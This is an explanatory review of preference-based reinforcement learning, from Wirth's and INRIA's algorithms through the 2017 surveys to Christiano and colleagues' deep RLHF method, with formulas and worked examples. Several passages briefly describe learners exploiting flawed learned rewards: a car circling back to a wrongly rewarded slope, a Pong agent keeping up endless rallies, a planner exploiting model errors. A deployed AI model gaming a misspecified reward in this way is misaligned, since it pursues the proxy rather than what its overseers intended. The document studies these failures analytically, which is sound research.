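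The numeric version had an advantage because all three tasks reward or penalize every step equally, which satisfies its assumption exactly. Wirth therefore tried a 5 × 5 grid with random step costs averaging 10. When the standard deviation of the costs was 1, the learned policy was 4.3% worse than the one learned by SARSA, a standard method that receives the reward at every step. When it was 3.33, the policy was 16.4% worse. Performance declined gradually as the costs varied more, but the grid was very small.

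SARSA outperformed the preference learners clearly on the pole, by less on the acrobot and only slightly on the car. Wirth then told the numeric learner exactly how much better each winning run was, and it improved only a little. He concludes that lacking feedback on individual steps probably hurts performance more than not knowing how much better one run is than another. This weakens the case for ratings, at least in tasks where a run can mostly be judged by its length.

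Both versions work only if runs pass through exactly the same states. For a robot with continuous positions and speeds, this almost never happens unless the designer groups similar states together. A utility function avoids this requirement because it can give similar scores to similar states.

### Learning a utility without a model of the environment

*Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) combined a learned utility with a policy improvement method that does not need a model of how actions change the state. Earlier methods for continuous tasks had to know or estimate such a model. The thesis describes the algorithm in detail, with some changes.

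The utility of a run is the sum of the utilities of its states. A state's utility depends on how close it is to several hundred reference states, which the program picks from the robot's experience. A single preference between two runs doesn't show which step mattered, but many preferences between runs with similar states gradually narrow it down. If a particular lean of the bicycle often appears in rejected runs, that lean and similar ones get a low utility.

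For the probability of an answer, the 2016 version mixed two rules. If N is the number of answers so far and d is the winner's lead in utility, then

P = (N − 1)/N · [1 if d > 0, otherwise 0] + (1/N) · 1/(1 + exp(−m·d))

The term in square brackets treats the evaluator as infallible, and the last term is the Bradley-Terry formula with an adjustable steepness m. For m = 1 and a lead of 1, the probability is 0.87 after two answers and 0.99 after 20. The learner becomes less tolerant of mistakes as the answers accumulate, which seems backwards if the evaluator is getting tired and making more of them. Wirth's thesis uses the Bradley-Terry term alone.

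As in the INRIA group's later work, the program keeps a distribution over utility functions. It scores each state by its average utility plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which draws the robot towards states whose utility is uncertain. Wirth and colleagues also tried a faster method from inverse reinforcement learning that finds a single utility function. The method maximizes the total margin by which preferred trajectories outscore the ones they were compared with, counting the difference double when a preference is violated.

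The policy update then has three steps. From all the recorded transitions, including those from old policies, the program estimates Q(s, a), the total utility it can expect after taking action a in state s. It then shifts probability towards actions with a high Q:

π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/η)

If two actions were previously equally likely and their Q values differ by 1, the better one gets a probability of 73% when η is 1 and 88% when η is 0.5. The designer sets a limit on how far the new behaviour may depart from the old, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the program calculates η from that limit. It then fits a new policy to the action probabilities, so that the robot can also choose actions in states it has not visited.

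The limit prevents rash changes and also keeps the policy varied, so the evaluator has different runs to choose between. A new answer from the evaluator can change the utility function so much that an old policy scores higher than the current one. In the thesis, Wirth therefore adds a step that rescores all earlier policies after each answer and continues from the best of them.

In each round the robot made ten runs and the evaluator compared one pair, which always included the best run so far. Over the 30 trials reported in the thesis, learning to balance a bicycle usually took five answers and the acrobot took up to a dozen, where preference Monte Carlo had needed hundreds. Wirth notes that part of this improvement probably comes from the more flexible policy rather than from better credit assignment. Five answers required about 50 runs, and each round took between one and 30 minutes of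 computation.

The main baseline was Programming by Feedback, INRIA's 2014 algorithm, which the new method outperformed on the INRIA group's own grid. On the bicycle task, with an evaluator who made mistakes, the new method was better in the typical trial but worse in the least successful quarter of trials. Wirth suspects that its runs resembled each other more, which made them easier to confuse. Akrour and colleagues had found the same effect in their grid, where a slow learner caused the evaluator to make more mistakes.

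Wirth also compared rules for choosing which question to ask. On a harder swing-up task, learning with the INRIA criterion, expected utility of selection, often stalled at a mediocre level. Learning got past that level quickly with a rule that picks the question whose answer is likely to change the distribution over utility functions most. When the robot cannot yet reach the important states, a question that mainly checks for an immediate improvement may not lead it there.

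### Learning from runs that get worse

The INRIA group found a way to order states without asking anyone to compare runs. In Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier's workshop proceedings *Preference Learning* (2012), David Meunier and colleagues from INRIA and Kyushu University describe teaching one robot to follow another. They placed the follower directly behind the leader and told both to drive straight ahead. Small differences between the robots' motors and wheels made them drift apart, until the follower lost sight of the leader after about 53 time steps on average. The follower's situation was best at the start and became steadily worse.

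The method, called direct value learning, turns this into a ranking. Within a run, each state should score higher than every later one, by the same margin as in the 2011 method. Eleven runs of 128 steps give 89,408 such comparisons, each between two individual states. The person has to choose a good starting position and a controller that will make it worse.

The follower robot represented each camera image as 4,800 numbers, which were counts of distinctive visual features in small blocks of pixels. It had no description of what the leader robot looked like. The learned weights were largest in the upper middle of the image, where the leader appeared at the start of each run.

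Here the program learns a value function, which estimates how promising a state is rather than its reward. To choose actions with it, the robot needs to know which state each action leads to. Meunier and colleagues approximated this by shifting the camera image sideways, since turning right makes the scene move left. The robot worked out which action would have been best a moment earlier and took that one.

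In the tests the leader steered around obstacles, which made it harder to follow than in training. The follower kept up for more than 60 time steps (about 30 seconds) in about 40% of cases. The researchers admit that a person could easily program a controller of similar quality. A version that gave each state a fixed value based on its time step did worse. It required all runs to deteriorate at the same rate, whereas a ranking allows one follower to lose the leader sooner than another.

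Sebag, Akrour and colleagues (2016) generalized the idea in *AIPOL* and called it anti-imitation. The person only has to know what can go wrong. If a bicycle starts upright and the rider acts at random, it soon falls over, so each state is probably worse than the one before.

They also removed the need to know where actions lead, by adding another ranking, of pairs of states and actions. The program ranks one pair above another if its action led to a higher-scoring state. The robot then takes the highest-ranked action in its current state.

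The bicycle task used 20 runs of five steps each. For the underpowered car, a single run of 1,000 steps was enough. The car started at the top of the hill with its engine idle, rolled down and swung back and forth in the valley. Friction makes each swing smaller, so the car has more energy in the earlier states of the run, and it needs energy to escape. Reversing up the rear slope therefore counts as progress under the ranking.

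Sebag and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is optimal if the best action is better than the others by a large enough margin, relative to how sharply the score changes between neighbouring states and how unpredictable the environment is. But the proof also assumes that the learned score ranks states in the same order as the true value function, and learning that order is most of the task. A rider acting at random sometimes corrects a wobble by accident, and the program would record the recovery as a deterioration. The researchers also name irreversible steps as an open problem, and note that the computation needed to learn to rank actions grows with the square of the number of recorded transitions.

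### Whether people judge what a run earned

The 2016 algorithm assumes that the evaluator prefers the run with the higher sum of step utilities:

U(τ) = u(s₀) + u(s₁) + u(s₂) + …

The same assumption lets the program use ordinary reinforcement learning once it has learned u. Wirth does not discount the terms, because the evaluator should not have to consider when something happened.

The assumption can fail when the evaluator uses information that the state leaves out. Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup and bring it to a table, and its state records only its position. A run that reaches the table without the cup visits the same positions as a successful one, so no sum over positions can distinguish them. Wirth warns that the assumption is easily violated when the expert has more information about the situation than the policy does. Adding "holding the cup" to the state would solve this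 case, if the designer anticipates it.

A more serious objection is that people may judge how promising a situation is rather than how much reward the run has earned. Consider two ten-step clips of the car, with a reward of −1 for each step spent in the valley. One ends with the car high on the rear slope, ready to roll forward and escape, and the other ends with it standing still at the bottom. Both have earned −10, so the Bradley-Terry model with summed rewards gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Anyone who understands the task would choose the clip that ends on the slope.

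A learner that assumes preferences depend on summed rewards can only fit this choice by giving the rear slope a higher reward. This treats a value as a reward, an error that can change what the car does. If the slope gives a high reward at every step and a run ends at the top of the hill, the car may collect more reward by returning to the slope repeatedly than by leaving the valley.

How much this matters depends on where the runs stop. Let V(s) be the reward still to come from state s, and suppose the evaluator judges a run by what it earned plus the change in its prospects:

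earned reward + V(last state) − V(first state)

If both runs start in the same place and continue until the task is over, V(first state) is the same for both and V(last state) is zero, so the evaluator ranks them by their summed rewards. Short clips make credit assignment easier because they contain fewer candidate steps, but they end before most of the consequences occur, so the judgement can depend mostly on what the evaluator expects to happen after the clip.

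Comparing whole runs avoids the objection only if the runs finish. In the 2011 maze, early runs often ended before reaching the green zone, and the fixed rule then preferred whichever run had come closer. This preference was still a judgement of the runs' prospects, although no person made it.

A learner can drop the assumption in two ways, both with drawbacks. It can treat the answers as judgements of value from the start, as Wirth and Fürnkranz did with chess positions and Meunier and colleagues did with camera images. It can then choose actions by looking one step ahead, but it needs to know where the actions lead. A value also depends on what the agent will do next and how the environment behaves, which, according to Wirth, makes it harder to transfer to a new task than a reward. Alternatively, the learner can score each run as a whole, as the INRIA group did in 2011, without inferring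 anything about individual steps. But it then has to search for policies by trial and error, without the methods that use rewards at each step.

In Wirth's credit assignment experiments, a program calculated the preferences from the summed rewards. This guaranteed that the assumption held, so the experiments cannot show which view of people is right. Only his chess data came from people, and it consisted of their judgements of prospects.

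In his thesis, Wirth returned to why the chess engine had remained weaker than the original. He replaced the margin penalty with a Bradley-Terry-type curve, which limits the influence of preferences that contradict the rest, and the engine became substantially stronger. He then removed every preference that disagreed with the original engine's evaluation. The learner recovered an evaluation as good as the original from the remaining data, even when it used only a tenth of it.

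Wirth concludes that the annotations contain enough information and that noise was the main problem. The improvement from the new curve supports his conclusion. The filtered data is much weaker evidence. He kept only the preferences that agreed with the original evaluation, so it is not surprising that the learner recovered that evaluation. The preferences he removed may have been mistakes, or they may have been sound judgements of something that the engine's 16 features do not measure.

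## The surveys of 2013 and 2017

Researchers in 2013 did not agree on what a preference was, or on what a learner could assume about its environment, so Wirth and Fürnkranz wrote a preliminary survey for that year's workshop in Prague. In it they proposed definitions and sorted five algorithms into two groups. In the 2017 journal survey, whose main table has 15 entries, Wirth and colleagues objected instead that most papers did not state the assumptions their algorithms depended on. They therefore classified the algorithms by their design choices and explained what each choice requires.

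### How the categories changed

In the 2013 survey, a preference is a relation between two sequences of states and actions. Comparing two actions then means comparing two one-step sequences. Wirth and Fürnkranz considered the main difficulty to be deriving preferences between policies from preferences between sequences. Relational approaches rank policies without scoring them, for example by stochastic dominance, while value-based approaches use scores.

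The value-based group contained the policy iteration algorithm of 2012, its successor that divided credit among shared states, and INRIA's Preference-based Policy Learning. The policy iteration algorithm fit poorly because it records whether one action beats another, but not how good an action is. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues put it and its successor in a category of their own, for algorithms that learn a preference model. They classed the two relational algorithms, the race by Busa-Fekete and colleagues and the method by Wilson and colleagues, as algorithms that learn a policy directly. The other 11 entries in the 2017 table are algorithms that learn a utility function.

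Two definitions changed as well. In 2013, preferring one state to another meant that every action in the first was better than every action in the second. In chess, giving away the queen in a winning position would then have to be better than the best move in a slightly worse position. The 2017 definition only requires the best action in the first state to be better than every action in the second. The other change was less helpful. Wirth and Fürnkranz had used separate symbols for indifference and incomparability, but the 2017 notation treats two options as indifferent whenever neither is strictly better. Wirth and colleagues still discuss incomparable trajectories, mostly as a case that existing algorithms rule out.

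In the 2013 survey, Wirth and Fürnkranz also described a "preference problem cycle". A policy produces trajectories, an evaluator compares them, and the program infers a reward function from the comparisons and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to learn a new policy from it. They noticed that every paper they knew tried to solve the whole cycle, although researchers already had methods for parts of it. In their view, only the step from preferences to a reward function, or directly to a policy, was new.

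### The formal definition

Wirth and colleagues define the task by six elements, (S, A, μ, δ, γ, ρ). S is the set of states, A the set of actions, μ the probability of each starting state, δ the probability that an action leads from one state to another, γ the discount factor, and ρ the evaluator's preference probability. The 2013 definition used a fixed preference relation instead of ρ, so it could not account for mistaken answers.

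The probability that a policy π produces a trajectory τ is

Pr(τ | π) = μ(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) · δ(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)

where ∏ₜ means multiplying the terms for all time steps. A policy satisfies the preference τ₁ ≻ τ₂ if it is more likely to produce τ₁ than τ₂. This condition is too weak, because the difference can be tiny, and a policy may be unable to satisfy all the preferences at once. The learner therefore minimizes a weighted sum of losses, one for each preference:

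L(π) = Σᵢ αᵢ · Lᵢ(π), for example with Lᵢ(π) = Pr(τ₂ | π) − Pr(τ₁ | π)

The weights αᵢ can determine what the robot does. Suppose a robot can take a long, safe route or a shortcut, and the shortcut works 10% of the time and otherwise wrecks the robot. The evaluator ranks a successful shortcut first, the safe route second and a wreck last, which gives three pairwise preferences. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability p, the three outcomes have probabilities 0.1p, 1 − p and 0.9p. If every weight is 1, the total loss is 1.6p, so the robot should never take the shortcut. If the preference for a successful shortcut over the safe route has a weight of 3 instead, the total loss is 2 − 0.6p, so the robot should always take the shortcut.

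Under this loss, weighting preferences equally means scoring each outcome by its wins minus its losses, which gives 2, 0 and −2. Choosing the weights is therefore as hard as choosing rewards. Wirth and colleagues suggest giving more weight to comparisons between the best trajectories, or to comparisons that involve dangerous trajectories when an accident would be serious. Every algorithm they reviewed weighted all preferences equally.

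### Comparing actions, states or trajectories

Comparing actions is the hardest option for the evaluator, who has to consider each action's long-term effects, but it leaves the computer the least to do. Once a program has the best action for each state it has seen, it only has to generalize that policy to other states. If the evaluator judges only immediate effects, the program cannot weigh a good choice in one state against a bad one in another. The 2012 algorithm used rollouts so that the evaluator would not have to predict an action's long-term effects.

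State preferences are slightly less demanding for the evaluator, who still has to foresee what will happen but does not have to compare individual actions. They also give the program more information, because they relate different parts of the environment. However, the program needs a model of which state each action leads to before it can turn these preferences into a policy.

When evaluators compare trajectories, they see the outcomes, and the computer has to handle credit assignment. Eleven of the 15 entries use trajectory preferences. Wirth and colleagues wrote that they knew of no algorithm that could handle two trajectories with different starting states, because the evaluator might prefer one merely for its easier start.

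### Learning a policy, a preference model or a utility function

The two algorithms that learn a policy directly have different drawbacks. Wilson's method needs a measure of distance between trajectories, which is hard to define for many tasks. The race needs no such measure, but it cannot reuse an answer about two policies to rank a third, so the evaluator has to make new comparisons for every pair. A preference model can apply earlier answers to new states, but both algorithms that use one need a fixed list of actions.

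A utility function saves the evaluator the most work, because the program can use it to score new trajectories. However, any errors in the function carry over to the policy, and the function has to rank every pair of trajectories. Wirth and colleagues write that a single score always exists if no two trajectories are incomparable, but the preferences must also be free of cycles. No score can represent the preferences of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

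They divide utility functions further by whether the score measures the prospects from a state, the quality of a whole trajectory or the reward for one step. For tasks without a well-designed set of policies to search, they favour rewards, because ordinary reinforcement learning can use them directly. But they warn that the link between fitting the preferences well and getting a good policy is unclear, because the policy also depends on how the environment behaves.

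### Queries, optimization and the environment

Some algorithms have the evaluator compare every pair of trajectories. Others, such as INRIA's Programming by Feedback, first search for the best trajectory to show the evaluator, who then answers one question. This saves the evaluator's time, but early in training the program uses many runs to optimize a score that is still badly wrong. A compromise is to stop the search early, get an answer from the evaluator, and continue with an improved score. The designer can choose when to stop to balance the number of runs against the number of questions.

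The person can also guide the search. In a 2010 method by Matt Zucker and colleagues, the expert could pick any state the planner had visited and add a preference about it. Jain and colleagues let users correct the robot's path, and the program treated the corrected path as better than the original. Both methods take more work from the person than choosing between two runs.

Some algorithms improve the policy by searching directly among its parameters. This is simple but takes many runs. Wirth and colleagues say it is usually limited to fewer than 100 parameters, although the INRIA group's networks had 121 and 210. Methods that estimate the value of states or actions can need fewer runs, but their errors may make learning unstable. Planning algorithms calculate a sequence of actions in advance, so they need an accurate model of the environment. A planner may exploit small errors in the model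 and choose a path that the real robot cannot follow.

Other algorithms don't plan but need a simulator that can start in any state. Model-free algorithms avoid both requirements, but most of them cannot reuse old runs, so researchers often run them in a simulator anyway.

Applied to three of the algorithms from earlier sections, the classification looks like this:

| | Policy iteration (2012) | Preference-based Policy Learning (2011) | Model-free method (2016) |
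|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator compares | Actions | Trajectories | Trajectories |
| What the program learns | Preference model | Utility function | Utility function |
| When it asks | After trying every action | After a short search | After each policy update |
| How it improves the policy | Takes the top-ranked action | Evolutionary search | Estimates values, then makes a limited change |
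| What it requires | Fixed list of actions, simulator that starts in any state | Policy with adjustable parameters | Nothing listed |

Only two of the 15 entries list no special requirements: the 2016 method and the deep learning method that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017.

### Tasks, answers and people

Nearly all the research used standard test problems, in which a program derived the preferences from a known reward. According to Wirth and colleagues, the better algorithms needed between 5 and 40 preferences to find an optimal policy on these problems, while the best chess results used 2.12 million. They write that Christiano and colleagues needed "several hundred", which is right for the simulated robots but not for the Atari games, which needed thousands.

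Wirth and colleagues describe in detail three applications that used human judgements, one of which is chess. In another, Kupcsik's robot arm handed a bottle to people who were sitting, walking or running. The arm's performance, averaged over five trials, rose steadily as the program updated the policy and levelled off after about 80 updates, but Wirth and colleagues could not tell how many preferences this took or how far the result was from the best possible.

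The third is Jain's work on planning a robot arm's paths, for example to move a glass of water past a laptop or a knife past a person. It covered 35 tasks, and an expert scored 2,100 trajectories from 1 to 5 to check the learned rankings. After 20 rounds of feedback, the agreement for the top-ranked trajectory was between 0.78 and 0.93, depending on the type of task. Wirth and colleagues call these figures a ranking error, but a score of 1 is perfect on this measure.

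They conclude that nobody could yet compare the algorithms satisfactorily. Even when two papers used the same task, they often differed in the amount of noise, the description of the state or the permitted actions. This limits what we can learn from the range of 5 to 40, since part of the variation comes from how much the researchers built into each task.

### The treatment of Christiano and colleagues

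The journal received the survey in December 2016. Wirth and colleagues revised it in November 2017, five months after the paper by Christiano and colleagues appeared, so they had time to include the new method in every part of the classification. Like the 2016 method, the new one uses comparisons of trajectories, learns a reward-based utility and collects preferences between policy updates. In the main table, the two entries differ only in their optimization algorithms.

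Wirth and colleagues single out the use of a deep neural network to represent the utility. Earlier methods needed hand-chosen features or became too slow on large problems, and the network "greatly improves on the scalability of the learning process". They see the number of preferences the method needs as its main weakness, and find it interesting that the method sometimes beat reinforcement learning with the true numerical reward.

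Some passages do not reflect the new paper. The discussion recommends deep reinforcement learning as a way to learn policies directly from sensor data, which Christiano and colleagues had already done with the screen images of Atari games. The claim that no algorithm could compare trajectories with different starting states is also out of date, since they compared clips that generally began in different states. Both passages probably date from the first submission.

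### Open questions in 2017

When clips start in different states, Wirth and colleagues suggest assuming that the evaluator judges each action's advantage, or how much better it is than what the policy would normally achieve from that state. If chance plays no part, the undiscounted advantages over a clip add up to the reward earned plus the change in prospects, the formula from the previous section, so an easy start no longer counts in a clip's favour.

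They list incomparable outcomes as another gap. Among the algorithms that learn a policy or a utility, only the racing algorithm could handle them, by treating them as ties. They propose a utility with several dimensions, such as tumour size and toxicity, and a program that returns a set of policies with different trade-offs. They also suggest giving much more weight to comparisons that involve dangerous trajectories, because none of the algorithms could guarantee a limit on the worst outcome.

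They also wanted better ways to combine different kinds of feedback. For example, a program could infer a utility from demonstrations and then refine it with comparisons. Their most general concern was how much human effort the programs required. Programs needed either a great many preferences or features that an expert had designed, and they lacked an efficient way to explore the environment and the evaluator's preferences together.

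### The later survey of RLHF

Paul Weng and Eyke Hüllermeier, who helped develop the racing algorithm, later wrote *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) with Timo Kaufmann and Viktor Bengs. They describe RLHF as building on PbRL. They give most space to robotics and control, where many of the basic techniques come from, and add a section on language models, which they say have been the recent focus.

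A later survey, in its April 2024 version, calls itself the "canonical continuation" of the 2017 survey. It is organized around feedback, collecting answers and training a reward model, followed by a chapter on learning the policy. It widens the choice between actions, states and trajectories to include feedback other than comparisons. Query generation is still a major topic, but there is no longer a separate chapter on whether the learner has a model of the environment.

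In the 2024 version, Kaufmann and colleagues describe the earlier survey as mainly about methods that learn policies without a reward model. This is hard to reconcile with a table in which 11 of 15 entries learn a utility function. The description is easier to defend if "reward model" means a model that scores individual steps, since only about a third of the entries have one. Their claim that reward models have since become dominant is better supported. They divide the field into methods that assume a utility and methods that do not, much as Wirth and Fürnkranz did in 2013, and concentrate on the first group because most work belongs there.

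Researchers also still doubt whether a well-fitted utility leads to a good policy. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a program learns its reward function from comparisons but uses it to train an agent, and that this mismatch can produce poor policies.

*A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes explicit preference models from methods that train the language model directly on the feedback. The direct methods correspond to learning a policy, a category with only two entries in the 2017 survey.

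The 2017 definition helps explain why this category became more useful. For a robot, the probability of a trajectory depends on δ, which is usually unknown. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or part of a word. Adding a given word to a given text always produces the same new text, so δ is 1. If the model gives the three words of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.18. A program can therefore calculate the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers without a distance measure or trial runs. Direct preference optimization, the 2023 method, uses these probabilities to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one than it was before this training. Two answers to the same prompt also meet the requirement of a common starting state.

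## What changed when comparisons were used to train deep networks in 2017

In June 2017, Christiano and five colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method that follows the same cycle as the INRIA and Darmstadt algorithms. They applied it to simulated robots that can move in dozens of independent ways and to Atari games, where the agent sees only the screen. They scored behaviour with a neural network instead of a weighted sum of features, and hired contractors to compare clips of one to two seconds.

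### Three processes running at once

The method trains a policy and a reward model, which gives a predicted reward to each observation and action. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
2. The program cuts clips out of the resulting trajectories and sends pairs of them to a person.
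3. The program retrains the reward model on the answers it has so far.

None of these processes waits for the others, whereas INRIA's robot had to wait for an answer before it could look for its next policy. Waiting would add a lot of time to the training of an Atari agent, which practised for 50 million time steps. But running the processes simultaneously means that the reward keeps changing while the policy is learning to maximize it, so Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that work well with changing rewards, A2C for the games and TRPO for the robots. TRPO limits how far each update can move the policy. According to Wirth and colleagues, it works much like the method that the Darmstadt group used in 2016, but with deep networks.

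The person can choose either clip, call it a tie or click "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip. The program discards every "can't tell", so incomparable outcomes, which had been very important to the Darmstadt and Marburg researchers, have no effect on the reward model.

To predict an answer, the program adds up the predicted rewards in each clip and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the difference. It also assumes that the person answers at random 10% of the time, and so picks each clip equally often in those cases. If R(σ) is the total predicted reward of clip σ, then

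P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 0.9 · 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(σ₁) − R(σ₂)])) + 0.05

If two clips each have 30 time steps and their average predicted rewards per time step are 0.1 and 0.05, their totals are 3 and 1.5. The plain formula then gives the first clip an 82% chance of being preferred, and the adjusted formula gives it 79%.

The adjustment matters more when the difference is large. If the totals differ by 10 and the person picks the worse clip, that answer adds 10 to the plain Bradley-Terry loss but only 3 to the adjusted one, so a careless click has less effect on training. The researchers made the adjustment because they assumed that people make some mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the right answer is. Under the INRIA noise model of 2014, by contrast, nobody errs when the difference is large enough.

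The program trains an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers. It fits each model by minimizing the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the answers, which here means the sum of −ln P described in the introduction. It then puts the three models' outputs on the same scale and averages them. To choose its questions, the program draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs, has each model predict the winner, and sends the person the pairs on which the three predictions vary most.

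Christiano and colleagues also removed hints about the goal from the environments. In the usual versions of these tasks, a run ends when the robot falls over or the player dies, which gives the agent information about what to avoid. They replaced most of these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn from the comparisons, and they covered the score on the Atari screen. Comparisons of equally long clips can't show whether all rewards should be higher or lower by the same amount, but this does no harm because the agent can no longer end a run early.

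### Results on robots and Atari games

The robot experiments used eight tasks in a physics simulator, such as making a four-legged robot run. With 700 human comparisons per task, the learned policies nearly matched those trained on the true reward. The researchers also tested a simulated evaluator that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. A learner given 1,400 of its answers did slightly better than one that received the true reward directly. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward.

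Human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was the four-legged robot, where human answers were more useful because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

Atari was harder. The human evaluators made 5,500 comparisons for each of seven games. With the simulated evaluator, the results compared with learning from the true score were as follows:

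| Game | Result with a simulated evaluator |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close, with only 3,300 comparisons |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Nearly as good in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Large improvement, but never as good |
| Enduro | Hard to learn, as it was from the true score |

On most games, people's answers worked about as well as the same number of simulated answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated answers. The researchers suspect that people's answers were less useful because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other and worked uneven hours, which could concentrate the answers in one part of training. On Qbert, the agent trained on people's answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

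On Enduro, a driving game, the agent trained by people did better than the one trained on the true score. An agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, so it learns little from the true score, but the contractors preferred clips in which the agent was getting closer to passing one. They were apparently judging the car's prospects, although their instructions for the games were to "Only decide on actions you actually witness in the clip". This helped on Enduro, but treating prospects as rewards can mislead a learner, as in the example of the car in the valley.

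The researchers also trained three behaviours for which no reward function existed. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300.

A person took three to five seconds on average to answer each comparison, and each experiment with human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Even on Atari, the person saw only about 0.55% of the agent's training, or 275,000 time steps in 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips.

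The evidence from human answers is weaker than it appears from these numbers. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run, whereas the others are averages of three or five runs. One of the researchers answered the questions for two of the eight robot tasks, and the researchers supplied all the answers for the three new behaviours.

### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues tested the parts of their method by removing one at a time, using the simulated evaluator to make the comparisons. Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training worked badly. As the policy changes, it reaches situations that the early clips did not cover, and the reward model may predict the wrong rewards for them. In Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept up endless rallies. The interactive European methods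 had some protection against this problem because they already alternated between learning and asking for preferences.

In tests on the robot tasks, single frames were much less informative than clips. A longer clip gave more information per answer but less per second of footage. People need a moment to understand even a short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length beyond which answering time grew in proportion to clip length.

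Another test bears on the Darmstadt group's case for ratings. Christiano and colleagues gave the learner the exact total reward of each clip instead of a comparison. On the robot tasks the learner did much worse, although an exact total contains more information. This is probably because rewards varied so widely in size that the network had trouble predicting them, whereas for a comparison it only has to predict which clip is preferred. On Atari, where the researchers had limited the size of the rewards, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. A program supplied these totals, so the test doesn't show how well people can rate clips, but Christiano and colleagues report that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

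The rule for choosing questions was less successful. In some tasks, the learner did better when the program picked the pairs at random.

### A point-by-point comparison

| | European groups | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learned score | Mostly a weighted sum of features | Neural network |
| Typical tasks | Pole, bicycle, small grid, simple robot movements | Eight simulated robots, seven Atari games |
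| What the person compares | Mostly whole runs | Clips of one to two seconds |
| Number of comparisons | About 15 to 30 in most INRIA tasks of 2012 and 2014 | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per game |
| Who answered | Mostly programs, sometimes the researchers | Contractors, the researchers and programs |
| Stated purpose | Tasks without a sensible reward | Communicating complex goals to capable systems |

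The neural network made the larger tasks possible. The Atari reward model takes four consecutive images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. A weighted sum of those numbers could not recognize an enemy ship exploding, because the ship may be anywhere on the screen. INRIA's clustering would not have worked either, because images would have produced far too many clusters.

However, Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler reward model would have been enough for the robot tasks, where the true rewards were quadratic functions of a few measurements. They used the network so that the same method would also work on tasks with more complicated rewards. A simpler model might have needed fewer than 700 comparisons.

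Christiano and colleagues reported using about two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more comparisons than INRIA's work of 2012 and 2014, but less than one order of magnitude more human time. If the earlier work used 15 to 30 comparisons, the 700 used for the robots are 23 to 47 times as many, and the 5,500 used for the games are 183 to 367 times as many. "Two orders of magnitude" is therefore a fair summary of the experiments as a whole, but too high for the robots and too low for the games.

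The claim about human time is harder to check, because a program gave most of the earlier answers, which took no human time. We can still calculate how long each earlier comparison would have had to take for the claim to hold. At three to five seconds each, 700 comparisons take 35 to 58 minutes. A tenth of that, spread over 15 to 30 earlier comparisons, is 7 to 23 seconds each. For the longest experiments, which took five hours, the figure is one to two minutes each.

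Some of them would have. If the maze robot of 2011 took ten steps a second, each run would have lasted 200 seconds, and watching all 39 would have taken more than two hours. But a bicycle that fell over did so within a few seconds, and the rule for the cancer task of 2012 needed only the patient's condition at the end. Akrour and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the Nao robot learned simple behaviours "in a matter of minutes". If that means ten minutes, five hours is 30 times as long. The claim is therefore plausible for the robot tasks, but it holds for the games only if we imagine evaluators watching long runs to the end.

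The contractors' role was also closer to that of INRIA's programs than the table suggests. They received written criteria for each task. For the one-legged robot, for example, the main criterion was that its centre should move to the right, and height was the tiebreaker. The experiments show that people with no knowledge of the algorithm can apply such a rule to short clips well enough to train a robot. They provide less evidence that the method can learn what a particular person wants. The backflip experiment comes closer to showing this, but the people who judged the clips had designed the algorithm.

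### Missing tools and untried ideas

The European groups could not have done the Atari experiments in 2011 or 2012, because DeepMind researchers first trained a deep network to play Atari games from the screen in 2013. TRPO followed in 2015 and the algorithm behind A2C in 2016. Some of these tools existed by the time Wirth and colleagues published their model-free method in 2016, so using radial basis functions and Gaussian processes was partly a choice, and a sensible one for learning from a few hundred runs.

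Better tools would not have solved the INRIA group's original problem either. The 2017 method depends on fast simulation, and the group had ruled out simulators for swarms. A physical robot taking ten steps a second would need 58 days of nonstop driving to collect 50 million time steps.

Other differences did not depend on deep learning. Any of the groups could have paid people to rank maze runs or treatment outcomes. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. The INRIA group used fixed rules instead of people to answer comparisons so that others could reproduce the experiments, and learners that needed only a few dozen answers did not need a team of evaluators. But without many human answers, the group could not check its assumptions about how people make mistakes.

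No technical obstacle prevented the groups from taking up safety as a purpose, either. They had described how an arbitrary reward leads to the wrong behaviour, and Christiano and colleagues connect this problem with the risk that AI systems will pursue goals other than ours. That concern also influenced what the 2017 team tried to reduce. If people are to guide systems that practise for thousands of hours, human attention per hour of practice matters more than the number of answers. Short clips, cheap evaluators and a reward model that works mostly without supervision all reduce that attention.

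### Asking where the reward models disagree

The 2017 method replaced expected utility of selection, the most distinctive part of INRIA's work, which had favoured questions whose answers were likely to lead to better behaviour. The new rule favours pairs on which the three reward models disagree, even if the answer would not change what the robot does.

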